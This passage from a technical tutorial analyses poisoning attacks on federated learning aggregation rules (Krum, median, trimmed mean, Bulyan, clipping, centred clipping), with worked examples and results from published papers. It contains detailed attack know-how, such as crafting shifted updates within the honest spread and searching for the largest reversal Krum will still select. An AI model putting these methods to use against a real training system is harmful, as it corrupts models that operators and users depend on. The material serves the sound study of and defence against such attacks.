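The loss $(w-3)^2$ illustrates the difference between the two sides of the threshold. Suppose all the honest clients have this loss, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model starts at $w = 1$. Without an attack, every round multiplies the distance to the best value by 0.8, so the distance falls from 2 to about 0.21 after ten rounds. When one client in ten reverses its gradient, the factor is 0.84 and the model needs thirteen rounds to get as close. An operator who knew of this minor slowdown could undo it by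 raising the learning rate. When the same client also enlarges its reversed gradient 19 times, the factor is 1.2. After ten rounds, the weight is more than 12 away from its best value and moving away faster each round.

FedAvg weights clients by dataset size, so its threshold depends on the malicious clients' share $p$ of the total weight: $\lambda > (1-p)/p$. If nine clients hold 600 examples each and a tenth claims to hold 5,400, the tenth gets half the weight and can cancel the others' combined update with an update of ordinary length. Han and colleagues leave dataset sizes out of their aggregation for this reason.

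The derivation also assumes that the malicious clients reverse a gradient close to the honest average. A client that knows only its own data can reverse only its own gradient. On non-IID data, that gradient points partly in a different direction from the honest average, so part of the reversal does not counteract it.

### Noise in millions of weights

Noise looks harmless in the one-weight example. If the tenth client sends a draw from a bell curve with $\sigma = 1$, the mean is 0.9 on average and lies between about 0.7 and 1.1 in 95% of rounds. The errors tend to cancel across rounds.

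A real model has many more weights. ResNet-18, the image classifier that Han and colleagues use in their analysis, has about 11 million. Suppose that the honest gradient has length 1 and consists of 100 entries of 0.1, with zeros everywhere else, and that one client in ten sends noise with $\sigma = 0.01$. In the 100 weights that matter, the mean contains a signal of 0.09 and noise of about 0.001, which nobody would notice. But the other weights receive noise of the same size and no signal. The expected squared length of a noise vector is $d\sigma^2$, because the squares add up over all $d$ coordinates. The noise in the mean therefore has a length of about

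$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{n} = \frac{0.01 \times 3317}{10} \approx 3.3,$$

against 0.9 for the honest part. Most of the step that the server takes is noise.

Errors in different weights don't cancel each other, because near a minimum the loss rises whether a weight is too high or too low. Let $h_k$ be the curvature of the loss in weight $k$, that is, how sharply it bends there, and ignore interactions between weights. To second order, $f$ independent noise clients add

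$$\frac{\eta^2 f \sigma^2}{2n^2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k$$

to the expected loss in one round, while the honest gradients lower it by roughly $\eta\,\frac{n-f}{n}\lVert g \rVert^2$. The sum runs over every weight in the model, so a tiny error in each can outweigh the whole gain. In the example, if all the curvatures were equal, the server would have to use a learning rate about fifteen times lower than it otherwise could before a step improved the model at all. (Large networks have many weights that hardly affect the loss, so the real penalty should be smaller.)

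As the model improves, $\lVert g \rVert$ shrinks but the noise does not. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that noise disrupts training most once the honest updates have begun to agree. An attacker who keeps $\sigma$ at the scale of honest updates loses most of this effect. The noise vector is then about as long as an honest update, and a tenth of that length in a random direction does little beyond shortening the step.

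The same $\sqrt{d}$ also weakens the guarantee for Krum, the rule that keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. Honest gradients are noisy too, since each client computes its gradient from a small batch of examples. If $\sigma$ now stands for that noise in each weight, the proof by Blanchard and colleagues holds only if the true gradient is longer than $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ times a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For ten clients with one malicious, the factor is about 4.8. With 11 million weights, $\sigma$ would then have to stay below about 1/16,000 of the gradient's length. Larger batches help, because quadrupling the batch size halves $\sigma$. But the true gradient goes to zero at a minimum, so the guarantee stops applying before training reaches one.

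### The mean and Krum in experiments

Blanchard and colleagues compared Krum with averaging for the conference version of their paper. According to the peer reviews of the draft, they used two small datasets, MNIST (60,000 images) and spambase (4,601 examples). They trained a small neural network on MNIST, with batches of only three examples for each honest client, both without an attack and with 33% of the clients malicious. Krum did much worse than averaging when there was no attack, but better when there was one.

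The small batches probably explain much of the lag. After 500 rounds with batches of three, Krum has used only 1,500 examples, while the mean has used $n$ times as many. A further experiment measured the error at round 500, for batches of up to about 100, to show how much accuracy is lost to robustness. One reviewer objected that this was still early in training, since 500 batches of 100 are less than one pass through MNIST. The reviewer also criticised the test of Multi-Krum because the server kept exactly $n-f$ updates, and $f$ is unknown in practice.

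Another reviewer voted against the paper, arguing that averaging would stay competitive at realistic failure rates, so Krum made sense only for someone certain that a third of the machines were faulty. This is a fair point about random failures but wrong about deliberate attacks, because a single client can reverse the average by sending the −19 among ten clients or the −1,999 among a thousand.

For accuracy figures there is the *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an undated project page whose numbers are a rough guide at best. It lists results on MNIST under the Gaussian attack from the Krum paper, averaged over repeated runs:

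| Rule | Accuracy under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|
| Mean | 9.8% |
| Krum | 90.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 93.8% |

The mean's 9.8% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten digits. This pattern agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who write that Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median can deal effectively with noise and sign flipping, but that both attacks still do notable harm when the server relies on basic outlier detection. Later attacks also succeed against the robust rules.

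### Norm clipping

A server can block very long updates, the attacker's most powerful tool, without comparing clients. It clips every update to a maximum length $C$ before averaging, as DP-SGD does with each example's gradient. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because the server multiplies each update by a factor that depends on the update itself. The $f$ malicious clients contribute at most $fC/n$ to the length of the mean, however large the numbers they send. The example changes as follows with nine honest clients sending 1 and a limit of 1.

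| What the tenth client sends | Mean | Mean with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 (nothing) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −9 (at the threshold) | 0 | 0.8 |
| −19 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

Clipping reduces every scaled reversal to an unscaled one. It works even better against noise, because the direction of noise is random. In the ResNet-18 example, a clipping limit of 1 cuts the length of the noise in the mean from 3.3 to 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the honest part.

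Plain reversal still removes a fraction $2f/n$ of every step, which is one fifth with one malicious client in ten and four fifths with four in ten. Lowering the limit doesn't reduce this fraction, because the server then shrinks the honest updates as well. With $C = 0.5$ and one malicious client in ten, the mean is 0.4, compared with 0.5 without the attack, so the loss is still one fifth.

A limit that is too high does more damage. Suppose that $C$ stays at 1 while the honest updates shrink from 1 to 0.1 as the model improves. Nine honest updates now add up to 0.9 and the attacker sends −1, so the mean points slightly backwards. Training stalls once honest updates have fallen to a ninth of the limit, because the attacker can again send an update nine times as large as an honest one, which cancels all nine. The server has to lower $C$ as training goes on and judge the right value from updates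 that include the malicious ones.

Non-IID data weaken the bound further. For example, honest updates of length 1 may point in such different directions that their average has length 0.25. Malicious clients who can estimate the direction of that average can each send an update of length 1 in the opposite direction. This reverses the mean when $f > 0.25\,(n-f)$, which takes just over a fifth of the clients instead of more than half.

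Han and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the server excludes any client whose update exceeds the limit. This brings the mean back to 1 if the attacker sends −19. But an attacker who knows or guesses the limit will send −1, and then the two versions give the same result.

After clipping, an attacker can still change an update's direction, but a plain reversal is conspicuous. Gupta and colleagues have the server average each client's updates over its last few rounds and flag any client whose average makes a wide angle with that of the median client. Noise is harder to attribute to an attacker, because an honest client with blurry photos also sends scattered updates. They separate the two by distance, expecting deliberate noise to lie further out, but admit that the line isn't clear-cut. In their tests, with a mixture of reversal, noise and flipped labels, the method lost only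 about 1% accuracy with up to 47.5% of the clients malicious. However, they assume that malicious clients attack in every round. The server also needs a history for each client, which is far easier to build for a dozen hospitals than for millions of phones that it seldom selects twice.

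## Small coordinated shifts within the normal spread

Honest clients' updates differ in every round because each client computes its update from different examples. In two attacks published in 2019, the malicious clients exploit this variation by all sending the same vector, which lies about as close to the honest average as an honest update does. Clipping barely changes such a vector, and a server that discards outliers may keep it while discarding honest updates.

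Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, take the honest mean and shift it a little in every coordinate:

$$g_{\text{mal},j} = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' values for weight $j$, and $z$ is the same for all weights. The malicious clients can estimate both from their own honest training, without seeing anyone else's updates. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, send a small negative multiple of the honest mean instead:

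$$g_{\text{mal}} = -\varepsilon\,\bar g$$

This attack is called inner product manipulation. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both attacks as $\bar g + \zeta a$. In the first, $a$ is the vector of standard deviations, with either sign because a bell curve is symmetrical. In the second, $a = -\bar g$, so $\zeta = 1.1$ gives $-0.1\,\bar g$.

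### How far the shift can go

Suppose that the server takes the median for each weight, and the malicious clients want their common value to be that median. A majority of the clients, $\lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor$ of them, then has to lie at or beyond the malicious value. The $f$ malicious clients count towards this majority, which leaves

$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$$

honest clients who have to lie further out. If the $n-f$ honest values follow a bell curve, the largest usable $z$ satisfies

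$$\Phi(z_{\max}) = \frac{n - f - s}{n - f},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. For 50 clients the majority is 26.

| Malicious clients | Honest clients needed further out | $\Phi(z_{\max})$ | $z_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 of 45 | 0.533 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 14 of 38 | 0.632 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 6 of 30 | 0.800 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 2 of 26 | 0.923 | 1.43 |

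A bolder value would gain almost nothing against the median. If the 12 malicious clients sent $\mu + 5\sigma$, the median would fall on an honest value not far from $\mu + 0.34\sigma$. So $z_{\max}$ is also roughly the furthest that $f$ clients can push the median of a bell curve. (Later attacks search for the best size of shift instead of calculating it from a bell curve.)

The 2019 preprint instead has $(n-s)/n$ on the right side of the formula, which gives 1.75 for 24 malicious clients. That can't be right, since only the honest values follow the bell curve. About 4% of the 26 honest clients lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations, which is one client, and the attack needs two. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, restated the condition with $n-f$ in the denominator (NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough*, 2019), and the table uses that version.

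The same vector can also get past Krum, which keeps the update with the smallest distances to its nearest neighbours. Let the honest values for each of $d$ weights scatter independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, while the squared distance between an honest update and the malicious one is about

$$(1 + z^2)\,d\sigma^2.$$

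For any $z$ below 1, the malicious update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other, because each honest update has its own random error in every weight and the malicious one has only the shift. Baruch and colleagues point out that a single malicious client is therefore enough against Krum, though the attacker still needs a few clients to estimate the mean and the spread. Submitting several identical copies is even more effective.

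### Why a small shift does harm

A constant shift accumulates over many rounds, whereas random errors partly cancel. If nothing opposes it, a shift of $0.34\sigma$ per round adds up to $34\sigma$ over 100 rounds, while the random error in the average of 38 honest clients adds up to only about $1.6\sigma$.

The honest gradients oppose the shift only once the weight has moved away from its best value. Suppose the loss is $(w-3)^2$ again, the honest gradients scatter around $2(w-3)$, and the server's rule always returns their mean plus $0.34\sigma$. The weight stops moving when $2(w-3) = -0.34\sigma$, which puts it $0.17\sigma$ below 3. Lowering the learning rate would shrink random noise but not this offset.

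In a model with many weights, the same calculation gives an excess loss of

$$\frac{z^2}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{h_k},$$

where $h_k$ is again the curvature of the loss in weight $k$. As with noise, tiny terms add up over all the weights. But here the curvature is in the denominator, so the weights in which the loss is nearly flat contribute most, because they drift a long way before the honest gradients stop them. With random noise it is the other way round, and flat directions hardly matter. A neural network's loss isn't a simple bowl, so the formula is only a guide to what happens there.

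### The dimension argument and Bulyan

A year earlier, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) had described another way to exploit the number of weights. The weakness was in Krum, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had helped design, and in similar distance-based rules.

A limit on the distance between updates can still allow a large change to a single weight. If a model has a million weights and honest values scatter with $\sigma = 0.01$, two honest updates lie about 14 apart, although they differ by only about 0.01 in a typical weight. If an attacker submits the honest mean with 10 added to one weight, that update is also about 14 from each honest update, because the squared distance is about $100 + 100$, where the first term comes from the honest scatter and the second from the added 10. Distance alone therefore doesn't distinguish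 the altered update from an honest one, even though one weight is off by a thousand standard deviations. In general, the attacker can change one coordinate by an amount of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, so larger models are easier to attack. A proof that training converges doesn't rule out this attack, because training may converge to a useless model.

Baruch and colleagues spread the attack across many weights. In a model with a million weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 across honest updates, shifting every weight by one standard deviation changes the update by a total length of 10, yet each weight stays within its normal spread.

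**Bulyan**, the rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed, addresses the first use of that room. It has two stages.

1. The server selects $n - 2f$ updates by repeated runs of Krum, as in the original Multi-Krum.
2. For each weight, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median.

The first stage limits the overall distance, and the second discards a value that is far off in one coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the attacker's leeway in any one coordinate to the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Here $\sigma$ must be read as the spread of whole updates, so the leeway is no more than one coordinate's ordinary share of that spread. The two-stage method requires $n \ge 4f + 3$ clients, whereas Krum needs only $n > 2f + 2$.

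Bulyan helps less against many small shifts, and its first stage may even make matters worse. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the server selects 27 updates. If all 12 malicious updates are selected, which is likely when they score best under Krum, their share rises from 24% to 44%. By the formula above, $z_{\max}$ then rises from 0.36 to 1.11. In the second stage, the server averages only three values per weight, and 12 identical malicious values near the median can easily supply all three.

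### What the shift did to MNIST and CIFAR-10

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on two small networks, one with about 80,000 weights for MNIST digits and one with about a million for CIFAR-10 photographs, and divided the training data among 51 clients. They first measured how sensitive training is to the shift by having all 51 clients send shifted values to the server, which took their plain mean.

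| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

These are the highest accuracies each model reached during training, so the final ones may be lower. Baruch and colleagues attribute the gap between the datasets to how much the clients' updates agree. Digits are easy to classify, so clients soon agree on how to change the weights, and the standard deviation of their updates is small. Clients disagree more on CIFAR-10, so a shift of the same number of standard deviations, $z$, moves the weights further.

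In the attack on CIFAR-10, 20% of the clients shifted every weight by one standard deviation. The preprint gives the accuracy losses as percentages. These must be relative to the starting accuracy, because Krum started at 59.6% and couldn't have lost 66 percentage points. The last two columns are converted on that assumption.

| Rule | Relative loss | Accuracy, about | Loss in points, about |
|---|---|---|---|
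| Mean | 28% | 43% | 17 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 27 |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 31 |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 39 |

The model was most accurate when the server used no defence. Averaging dilutes the shift, since a shift of one standard deviation by a fifth of the clients moves the mean by only 0.2 standard deviations, while Krum can return a malicious update undiluted. With Krum, the model reached 20% accuracy, close to the 20.9% it reached when every client shifted its values by the same amount. It lost a third of its accuracy under Krum when only 5% of the clients were malicious. The aggregation rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, where 12 of the 51 clients shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations.

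The mean is still not a safe choice, because one client can control it with a single enormous update. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one client use that older attack and the rest use the small shift.

Every loss in the table is relative to 59.6%, the accuracy of the plain mean without an attack, so the losses don't quite isolate the impact of the attacks. The accuracy Krum loses even without an attack could be a large part of its 39 points.

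The attack also worked at a larger shift than the theory allows. For 12 malicious clients out of 51, the derivation allows a shift of 0.36 standard deviations against the median, but the MNIST test used 1.5. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 as a cautious step down from the 1.75 in their example, which has twice as many malicious clients. For Krum, the distance calculation gives a limit of about 1.36 for 12 copies among 51 clients, so it favours the honest updates at 1.5, yet the server selected the malicious ones. The bell-curve argument broadly explains why small shifts succeed, but it doesn't predict exactly when they stop working.

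One conference reviewer asked whether the result was a tautology, since it showed only that robust rules fail when honest updates vary more than the rules' proofs assume. The objection is logically fair, but nobody had known how easily ordinary training would violate that assumption. Another reviewer noted that it was unclear from the evaluation whether the malicious clients had seen the honest updates. If they had, the tests wouldn't support the claim that the attack works without that access.

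A third complaint was that the paper claimed to defeat all existing defences without testing Draco, in which several clients compute the same gradient and the server corrects the wrong answers. The omission matters less in federated learning, because Draco needs clients to compute on the same data and each client's data stay private.

Baruch and colleagues' published abstract makes the broader claim that fewer than 25% of the clients, working together, could halve accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the photograph task.

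### A small step in the wrong direction

Xie and colleagues start from a gap in what the robust rules promise. The proofs for the median and Krum limit the distance between the server's combined update and the true gradient. But training makes progress only if the two point in broadly the same direction, that is, if their inner product is positive:

$$\langle \nabla F(w),\, \text{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n) \rangle > 0$$

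As the model improves, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the permitted distance doesn't. Eventually a vector within that distance can point backwards.

Suppose that three honest clients send −0.3, 1.0 and 2.3 for one weight, with a mean of 1.0, and that two malicious clients each send −0.1, which is $-\varepsilon\bar g$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The sorted values are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 1.0 and 2.3. The median is −0.1, so a server that uses the median moves the weight in the wrong direction. The mean of the five values is 0.56. By the threshold for scaled reversals, each malicious client would have to send a value below −1.5 to make the mean negative.

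The trick depends on the honest client that sent −0.3. If the honest values had been 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with the same mean, the median would have been 0.8 and the attack would only have slowed training a little. What matters is the spread of the honest values relative to their mean. For the median, at least $s$ honest values must have the wrong sign, the same $s$ as in the shift attack. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this happens when

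$$|\bar g_j| < z_{\max}\,\sigma_j.$$

For the attack to work when 12 of 50 clients are malicious, the honest mean for a weight has to be less than about a third of a standard deviation. The limit rises to 1.43 standard deviations with 24 malicious clients. Small batches, non-IID data and a nearly trained model all make the condition easier to meet.

Xie and colleagues prove a version that doesn't assume a bell curve, for the worst case in which the honest clients outnumber the malicious ones by one. With $h$ honest clients, their condition is $|g_j| < \sigma_j/\sqrt{h-1}$ in every coordinate. This is correct if $g_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in that round, because the smallest of $h$ numbers is never higher than their mean minus $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$. In the preprint, however, they state the condition for the underlying distribution, where it can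 fail. For example, if every honest value is either 0 or 1 and a 1 is rare enough, the condition holds, but the median can't be negative because no honest value is.

Malicious values can be large against the median, which ignores their size, but must be small against Krum, which would otherwise reject them for being too far from the honest values. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious values of −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and keeps the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of each malicious value are the other two malicious values, 0 and 0.02, which give it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0. The server therefore keeps −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

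The general result for Krum says that this will happen whenever the number of honest clients exceeds

$$\frac{2(\varepsilon+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 2,$$

provided that the server tolerates as many malicious clients as Krum allows, that no honest update lies further from the honest mean than the length of that mean, and that no two honest updates are closer together than $\varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula asks for more than 20 honest clients, and for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for more than 884. The experiments needed far fewer. (One remark in the preprint leaves out the minus sign when it describes how to build the malicious update. The theorem and the experiments have it.)

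Those experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and repeated each run ten times. The attack began only after training had made some progress, in one case at the 100th epoch. Xie and colleagues published training curves but not final accuracies.

| Rule | Malicious clients | Values of $\varepsilon$ that broke training | What the rule withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
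| Median | 12 of 25 | 0.1 and 10 | −10, where the malicious updates point the right way |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | small values, and also 1 | 10 |

When the malicious clients sent only zeros ($\varepsilon = 0$), training under the median got stuck. Krum succeeded at $\varepsilon = 10$, which explains why its designers had missed the problem. They had tested it against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum can handle. Yin and colleagues tested the median with flipped labels, which probably produced malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they do less harm.

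The malicious shares of 48% and 44% are a serious limitation because they are the most that each rule could tolerate even in theory, and no operator would expect to face them. The shift attack was effective with a malicious share of 20%, and with 5% against Krum.

### Why a server without memory fails

The aggregation rules described so far use no information from earlier rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no such rule can fully recover from these attacks.

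For example, a hundred clients report on one weight, and in every round about 90 send 0 and about ten send 3. The clients could all be honest but have erratic data, each with a one-in-ten chance of drawing a batch that gives 3. The true gradient is then 0.3, and the weight should move. Or 90 clients could be honest, with a true gradient of 0, while ten malicious ones send 3 every time, in which case the weight should stay where it is. A server that keeps no record of who sent what receives the same hundred numbers either way, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of the two cases. If the server did keep records, they would show within a few rounds that the 3s always come from the same ten clients.

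The theorem covers every rule whose result stays the same if the clients' names are shuffled in each round. That includes Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is malicious and honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, there is always some problem with curvature of at least $\mu$ on which the model's expected loss stays above the optimum by at least the order of

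$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long training lasts. (The number of clients has to be large enough, and grows slowly with the number of rounds.) In the example, the two possible gradients differ by 0.3, whose square is 0.09, and $\delta\sigma^2$ is $0.1 \times 0.81$, about the same.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that some robust rules fail even when no clients are malicious. They trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before, and each of the 16 clients computed a gradient from a single picture. Most gradients in a round then came from the two most common classes. Krum and the median discarded the other gradients as outliers, and the model never exceeded 75% accuracy, the share of the data in those two classes. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

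### Worker momentum and centred clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. With **worker momentum**, an honest client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. An honest client's random errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to about a tenth and their spread from $\sigma$ to about $0.32\sigma$. A malicious shift that is the same in every round doesn't cancel. With $\beta = 0.99$, the honest spread falls to about $0.1\sigma$, and a shift of $0.34\sigma$ becomes an obvious outlier. The attacker can shrink the shift to match, but then it does less damage. Malicious clients can ignore the formula, but the protection comes from the honest clients' agreement.

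The second part, **centred clipping**, is how the server combines these averages. Ordinary norm clipping limits how far an update lies from zero. Centred clipping limits how far it lies from a reference point $v$, for which the server uses its own combined update from the round before:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

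Suppose the last combined update was 1.0 and the limit $\tau$ is 0.2. Nine honest clients send 0.9 and a malicious one sends −19. Each honest update differs from the last combined update by −0.1, and the malicious update's difference is clipped to −0.2. The average of these ten differences is −0.11, so the new combined update is 0.89, compared with an honest average of 0.9. Norm clipping with a limit of 1 would have given 0.71. The method's computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum and Bulyan have to compare every pair.

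For centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after $l$ repetitions within one round, starting from $v_0$, the expected squared error is at most

$$3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\;\mathbb{E}\lVert v_0 - \bar m \rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $\bar m$ is the honest average and $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The result holds for $\delta$ up to 0.1. It has the right form, because the error vanishes when there are no malicious clients or when the honest ones agree perfectly. But the constant is enormous. With 10% malicious, the bound allows a squared error of $400\rho^2$, far more than the server would get by picking one honest client at random. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they didn't try to improve the constants.

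Momentum then turns a limit for each round into a guarantee for the whole of training. After $T$ rounds with suitable step sizes, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)},$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows. A constant floor no longer remains, as it does for a rule without memory. Malicious clients can still delay training. With 50 clients and 10% malicious, the bracket is six times as large as it is with none, so the same bound takes about six times as many rounds, even if one ignores the constants. The guarantee works with any rule that meets the paper's definition of robustness, not just with centred clipping.

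Karimireddy and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients (20%) were malicious, except in the tests of inner product manipulation, where 11 (44%) were. Both shares are well above the 10% that the proof for centred clipping covers. Momentum generally helped every rule against every attack, and centred clipping did best in almost all the runs. Against the two attacks from 2019, it performed very nearly as well as training without an attack. These results are also presented as curves.

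Another test makes it less clear how much clipping helps against small shifts. Without momentum, accuracy barely changed as the limit $\tau$ went from 0.1 to 1,000. A limit of 1,000 presumably clips almost nothing, and without clipping the formula reduces to the plain mean. This fits the earlier finding by Baruch and colleagues that small shifts harm the mean least. Clipping is still needed against attackers who send very large updates.

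The guarantee assumes IID data and a fixed set of malicious clients. If the set can change from round to round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory, and convergence becomes impossible. Xie and colleagues allow such changes, and their experiments replaced a new random subset of the updates each time. Karimireddy and colleagues answer that a server can register its clients in advance so none can pose as another. That's practical in cross-silo systems, but phones that rarely take part have no recent gradients to average.

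The reference point $v$ is also a weakness, because any client that knows the learning rate can recover it from the server's last step, which is the difference between two successive global models. An attacker who also guesses $\tau$ can send $v$ plus a vector of length $\tau$ in any direction, and the server won't clip it. Each client can shift the aggregate by at most $\tau/n$, but all the malicious clients can push the same way in every round, and each round's shift moves the reference point for the next round.

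*Byzantines can also Learn from History: Fall of Centered Clipping in Federated Learning* (2022) introduces an attack called ROP and compares it with older attacks in twelve CIFAR-10 configurations.

| Attack | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROP | 18.2% | 57.6% |
| Shift by $z$ standard deviations | 29.9% | 60.8% |
| Inner product manipulation | 48.6% | 84.5% |
| Bit flipping | 46.6% | 81.7% |

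ROP lowered accuracy more than inner product manipulation in all twelve configurations, and more than the shift attack in nine. The shift attack was the most damaging in the other three, and the model's accuracy against it did not get much above 60% in any of the twelve.

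## Updates built against a known aggregation rule

The shift attack and inner product manipulation build their updates the same way whatever rule the server uses. An attacker who knows the rule can instead work out which updates make it return the worst result. Minghong Fang, Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues pose this as an optimisation problem in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2020). They point out that an attacker may not have to discover the rule, since a company might publish it to win its users' trust.

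### The directed deviation objective

Let $u$ be the combined weight change that the server would compute in a round if every client were honest, and $u'$ the one it computes under attack. For each weight $j$, the attacker notes only the honest direction: $s_j = 1$ if the weight would rise and $s_j = -1$ if it would fall. The malicious clients then choose their updates to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\,(u_j - u'_j).$$

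Each term measures how far the attack moves one weight opposite to its honest change. If the honest change to two weights is (0.5, −0.2) and the attack turns it into (0.3, 0.1), the terms are 0.2 and 0.3, and the total is 0.5. The attacker solves the problem again in every round, and Fang and colleagues expect the deviations to accumulate.

They also tried the simpler goal of moving each weight as far as possible in either direction. Against the trimmed mean and the median, this left a logistic regression classifier for MNIST digits with error rates of 10% and 12%, slightly better than without an attack. The directed objective produced 52% and 29%. A likely reason is that the direction in which a weight is easier to move depends on how the honest values happen to be skewed in that round, so an attacker who ignores direction pushes the right way about as often as the wrong way.

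### Finding the worst update that Krum will select

Krum returns a single client's update, so the attacker needs the most harmful vector that still gets the lowest score. A search over all vectors with thousands or millions of entries would be hopeless. Fang and colleagues therefore consider only updates of the form

$$g_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda s,$$

which move every weight by the same distance $\lambda$ against its honest direction. The attacker then has a single number to find.

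During the search, the attacker assumes that all $f$ malicious clients send this same vector. Each copy has $f-1$ neighbours at distance zero, so its score includes only $n-2f-1$ distances to honest updates. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that leaves 59 distances, while the score of an honest update is the sum of 78.

No $\lambda$ above a certain limit can succeed:

$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{S_{\min}}{(n-2f-1)\,d}} + \frac{\max_i \lVert g_i \rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

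Here $S_{\min}$ is the lowest Krum score among the honest updates, counting only honest neighbours, and the maximum runs over the honest updates. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. The vector $-\lambda s$ has length $\lambda\sqrt d$. If that is much greater than the length of every honest update, the vector is far from all of them and its score exceeds $S_{\min}$.

The attacker starts $\lambda$ at its upper limit, runs Krum on its own computer, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the malicious update. The attacker gives up if $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001. If all values below the largest workable $\lambda$ also work, the search ends within a factor of two of that maximum.

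The earlier Krum example had six honest values (0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5) and three malicious clients that sent −0.1. If these values are weight changes, the honest mean raises the weight by 0.22. The lowest honest score is 0.106, for the value 0.14, so the upper limit on $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{0.106/2} + 0.5 \approx 0.73$. As the attacker halves $\lambda$ from this limit, Krum rejects −0.73 and −0.365 but selects −0.18, and the weight falls by 0.18. The largest $\lambda$ that works is about 0.22, more than twice the 0.1 used in the original example.

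Once the attacker has $\lambda$, one of its clients sends $-\lambda s$ and the rest send random vectors within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that vector, because a server could easily spot exact duplicates. The search for $\lambda$ is slow because each trial compares every pair of updates. Zhang and colleagues found that training on MNIST took 97 times as long with this attack as without one.

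The attacker can use a larger $\lambda$ when the honest updates are more scattered. If every weight has standard deviation $\sigma$ around a mean near zero, the distance calculation for the shift attack allows a $\lambda$ of about $1.3\sigma$ when 20 of 100 clients send copies of the malicious update. The vector $-\lambda s$ moves each weight in the direction the attacker estimates to be harmful, whereas the shift attack can change each weight by the same amount but moves them all up or all down, so many move in a helpful direction.

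With partial knowledge, the attacker averages the $f$ honest updates its own clients would have sent and takes the direction from the signs of that average. It then looks for a $\lambda$ at which Krum picks the crafted vector over those $f$ updates. If no $\lambda$ works, it adds copies of the crafted vector one at a time until some $\lambda$ does.

### Making the server trim honest values

Suppose five honest clients send updates that raise a weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients send 0.7 and 0.75. A server that uses the trimmed mean and drops two values at each end removes both malicious values, but it also removes 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining three values average 0.9, while the honest average is 1.0. The median of all seven values is also 0.9.

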